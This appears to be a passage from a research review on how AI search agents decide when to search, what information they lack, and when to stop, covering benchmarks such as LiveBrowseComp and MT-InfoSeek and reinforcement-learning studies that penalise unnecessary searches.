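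The LiveBrowseComp benchmark is designed to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built it. The facts come from regularly updated records of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and the researchers left out widely covered events. Reviewers discarded a question if they could find the same information on older pages or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

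A question can require recent information even when its answer is old. One question describes a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and asks about a similar flaw in an email marketing tool, with a severity score 0.7 points higher than the first. The answer is 2020, but identifying the flaw in the email tool requires the 2026 flaw's score.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. The models also ranked somewhat differently on the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version.

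To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave both sets to people who hadn't helped to write them. Each person had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions probably weren't harder overall. Very recent pages could still be harder for an agent's tools to find or read than for a person with a browser.

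The scores on the new benchmark are also good evidence that agents can find answers they don't already know. The models could answer almost none of the questions from memory, so nearly all of their correct answers depended on what they found by searching. Eight of the 11 models scored higher than people, who got 31%. Knowing the answer in advance inflates scores on older benchmarks, but it doesn't explain all of an agent's success.

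Some claims that search makes models worse are based on very little data. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 103 scientific search tasks and reports that search sometimes lowered accuracy by reinforcing a model's first hypothesis. GPT-5.1's score on the database tasks fell from 17.95% to 15.38% when it could search, but there were only 39 of these tasks, so the drop is one question. Search raised the same model's score from 9.38% to 34.38% on tasks that required finding a paper from a vague description.

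### Why agents search when they know the answer

An agent may also search for something it could have answered correctly by itself. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, an early study of the problem, called this tool overuse and measured it as follows:

overuse rate = share of questions the model can answer unaided × share of those on which it calls a tool

If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions unaided and calls a tool on 40 of those 80, its overuse rate is 40%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B had an overuse rate of 66.2%. It could solve about 82% of the problems unaided, so it called a tool on roughly four fifths of those.

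Qian and colleagues trained models on examples that mixed easy steps with steps that required a tool, each with a written reason for using the tool or not. Tool calls fell by 24% on average and performance rose by 37%. Llama's tool overuse rate on GSM8K fell to 37.8%, but on a set of harder maths problems it hardly changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. The trained models still sometimes ran code to check a calculation as simple as 30 × 40 ÷ 2.

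GPT-4o helped label which steps needed a tool, and the labels were the same for every model. A model could therefore do well without learning the limits of its own knowledge, as with MeCo, the probe-based method for controlling tool calls.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how a model's search habits develop during reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training adjusts its weights to make what it did in the highest-reward attempts more likely. If only the final answer earns a reward, searching sometimes helps and is never penalized. By step 50, the model was searching on nearly every question. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

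A fixed penalty for every search made the model avoid searches it needed, and its training collapsed around step 250. A fixed list of questions that don't require a search would also work poorly, because the model learns to answer more questions without searching as it trains. The share it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Tang and colleagues therefore kept measuring what the model knew. During training it attempted each question eight times, four with search and four without. If at least two of the four attempts without search were right, the question counted as one the model could answer alone. If none of them was right but at least one attempt with search was, the question counted as one that required a search. The remaining questions carried no search penalty. The reward for a fully correct answer was then:

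reward = 1 − 0.05 × number of unnecessary searches

If the model could answer a question without searching, every search counted as unnecessary, so a correct answer after three searches earned 0.85. If the question required searching, only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt counted as unnecessary. When the fewest was two, a correct answer after three searches earned 0.95. Wrong answers received no search penalty, and the penalty began only after the model's accuracy had stopped improving.

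The table compares this method with training on the final answer alone. The figures are averages over seven question sets.

| Model | Reward | Right answers | Searches per question | Share searched among questions it could answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer only | 46.5% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With search penalty | 45.8% | 1.13 | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer only | 50.2% | 2.94 | 100% |
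| Qwen2.5-7B | With search penalty | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Final answer only | 53.6% | 2.21 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | With search penalty | 52.8% | 1.25 | 47.5% |

After training on the final answer alone, all three models searched on every question they could have answered themselves. With the penalty, they made 43% to 67% fewer searches and lost only 0.7 to 1.5 points of accuracy on average, so most of the searches they skipped were probably unnecessary. Accuracy fell more on some question sets. For example, Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 points on HotpotQA, which has multi-step questions.

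These results don't establish how well the models know what they know. Measuring how well they target their searches would also require knowing how often they searched on questions they could not answer alone. The remaining searches also varied a lot with the kind of question. Of the questions it could answer unaided, Qwen2.5-7B still searched on 78.0% in MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, but only 29.4% in TriviaQA. It may have been less sure of its answers in MuSiQue, or it may have learned that long questions usually need a search.

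One comparison does suggest that the model's own knowledge matters. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8% when the researchers sorted the questions only once, using the model as it was before training, and never updated the categories. A stronger test would sort the questions by what a different model could answer, as Moon did for declining to answer.

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't always lead to too much searching. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained the same 3B model in a similar way, and in 23.4% of its runs it skipped the search, repeated a query or wrote an invalid one. Training the model first to retrieve documents containing the answer, and only afterwards to answer, reduced the rate of these faults to 7.0%. Their method rewards a successful search even when the model already knows the answer, whereas Tang and colleagues penalise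 such searches. The two studies suggest that rewarding only the final answer gives developers little control over how an agent searches. Habits learned in this way may also explain some of the requests for help that models made when asking guaranteed a loss.

### What happens in long searches

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, examined complete logs from six agents that answered 830 questions using the same search engine and a fixed library of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked which documents were relevant to each question and which were sufficient to answer it, so the researchers could tell whether each search had found anything useful.

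Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches added no new relevant document. The agents that searched most were not the most accurate. In the table, a repeat is a query with almost the same words as the previous one.

| Agent | Right answers | Median searches per question | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 5.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 0.4% |
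| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 0.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 0.0% |

Even the weakest agent rarely repeated a query word for word. Most of the unproductive searches used different words but still found nothing new. However, the count of repeats misses paraphrases and returns to a query from ten searches earlier. A search that adds no relevant document may also still help by ruling out a wrong candidate.

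Agents usually found useful evidence early or not at all. Searches that ended in a wrong answer, or in no answer, were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but the last new piece of evidence came only slightly later, and most of the extra searching found nothing new. In about half to two thirds of these unsuccessful cases, the agent had never found a document sufficient to answer the question, so it had good reason to continue. Liu and Zhu therefore don't treat the extra length as simply a failure to stop. In the terms used here, the agent's monitoring may have been adequate, since it kept searching while it lacked the answer, but its choices of what to try next were poor.

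One question shows how a fixed framing can cause this. It gave several clues to a place, including that it borders a region of a neighbouring country. The place was Idaho, and the answer was its state bird, the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 decided that the place could be outside the United States and settled on Uttarakhand in India. It then reinterpreted the other clues to fit and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another until it reached Idaho. The two agents made almost the same number of searches, 38 and 37.

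Trying many candidates isn't always better. On another question, GLM 5.1 identified the author of an article by fixing one clue at a time, while Kimi K2.6 made 90 searches in many directions and never found the author. Across all 830 questions, GLM correctly answered 109 that Kimi missed, and Kimi correctly answered 68 that GLM missed.

Agents also kept searching after finding what they needed. Once an agent had retrieved its first sufficient document, 57.9% to 74.0% of its later searches added nothing new. Some of these searches may have been reasonable checks, but the agents had no good rule for when to stop checking. People tend to stop searching when they have a good enough answer, get tired or decide that more effort isn't worthwhile. According to Liu and Zhu, agents usually stop when they produce an answer or reach a fixed limit. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38.0% of its runs without an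 answer, mostly because search results had filled its context window.

Limiting the number of searches might save effort while losing a moderate share of correct answers. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping every agent after 20 searches would preserve at most 86% to 92% of its correct answers. The actual share could be lower, because the estimate assumes that an agent forced to stop early would give the same answer it gave when allowed to continue.

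The study also compared agents on 366 questions for which some found a sufficient document and others didn't. Agents were right 73.8% of the time when they found one and only 2.2% of the time when they didn't. A model that suspects the right answer can search for it by name, which makes the supporting document much easier to find. Prior knowledge may therefore contribute to an agent's success even when the log shows that it found the evidence. This may explain why agents that found no such document were so rarely right, even though models in the experiments without tools could answer many such questions from memory.

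### Identifying what is missing

Researchers can't easily tell exactly which information an agent lacked on the open web, so some have built problems in which they know what is missing. Each problem in *QuestBench* (2025) is missing the value of one variable needed to solve it, and the model has to pick that variable from a list.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this design to problems with several missing facts. Suppose a player knows that a hidden animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The player can ask whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. The player needs all three answers to be certain of identifying any of the four, so the problem has a degree of 3. If the animal is a shark, though, the question about gills is enough.

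The MT-InfoSeek benchmark has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. It records separately whether a model collected enough facts to determine the answer and whether it then answered correctly. The distinction matters because a model can ask poor questions and still guess the right answer. On an earlier medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters answered about 60% to 70% of cases correctly before it had asked anything.

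In the logic problems, models nearly always noticed that something was missing, wrongly judging a problem complete only 0.6% of the time. They were much worse at judging how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

The models also had trouble identifying which facts they needed. No model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% of the time when three were. Telling the models how many facts to pick helped only a little. They could solve the logic problems when given the missing facts, so most of the difficulty was in working out what to ask for.

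If a model's first question was irrelevant but its second was useful, it went on to collect sufficient facts almost as often as if the first had been useful. The difference was within 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models. Whether a model kept asking mattered more than whether its first question was useful. When three facts were missing, models that took more turns tended to do better.

This appears to contradict Liu and Zhu's finding that unsuccessful agents searched for longer. The settings explain much of the difference. In MT-InfoSeek, a relevant question always receives an informative answer, so the usual mistake is to stop too early. On the web, searches can fail repeatedly even when the model is looking for the right thing. A good stopping rule therefore has to depend on whether the evidence is sufficient rather than on the number of searches.

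Other parts of the benchmark tested what models did with the answers. In the medical problems, models were less accurate if they asked in the wrong order, even when they collected every necessary fact. In a game of 20 questions, the researchers gave several models the same finished list of questions and answers. Some identified the hidden object much more reliably than others, so asking good questions and updating on the replies are partly separate skills.

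MT-InfoSeek is the best of these tests of whether a model can identify missing information, but the information is missing from the problem rather than from the model's own knowledge. The same facts are missing for every model, and a model can work out which ones from the rules of the problem. To test self-knowledge as well, researchers could write questions that each depend on three invented facts, teach two copies of a model different pairs of those facts, and check whether each copy searches only for the fact it hasn't learned.

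### Choosing what to learn

In all of these studies, someone other than the model chose the question. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) came closer to letting a model decide what to learn. The researchers adapted a game in which a player chooses one of six potions on each turn and tries to work out its recipe, finding out only whether the attempt succeeded. After a short practice and 144 free choices, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions. The researchers compared 50 runs of each of five models with 175 people.

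People picked a correct recipe on 40% of their free turns and scored 64% on the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free turns but worse on the test, largely because they kept choosing potions they already knew how to make. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly in both parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more widely and scored nearly perfectly on the test of the six potions.

A model that repeats a known recipe may still be aware of what it doesn't know. Nobody told the players about the test, so a model may have treated making successful potions as the aim of the game. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. Prompting GPT-5 and Qwen to reason step by step somewhat narrowed the gap between their free turns and the test, but GPT-5 still chose its goals in much the same way.

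Gemini's results are consistent with choosing goals in order to learn. But the researchers supplied the list of six potions and asked for a choice on every turn, so Gemini didn't have to notice unprompted that there was something to learn. A player could also do well by working through the list in order, without tracking which recipes it hadn't learned. A closer analysis would check whether a model moved on once it had mastered a recipe and returned to the ones it still got wrong.

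None of these studies shows a model choosing its own learning goal without an assigned question or task. An experiment could test this by giving a model access to a library and a fixed number of searches, but no question or list of topics. Researchers would first measure what the model could answer unaided, then check whether it looked up things it would have got wrong. The model would also need an external memory to keep what it found for a later session. Even then, the harness would have to start the session, and the wording of its first prompt could easily suggest a goal.
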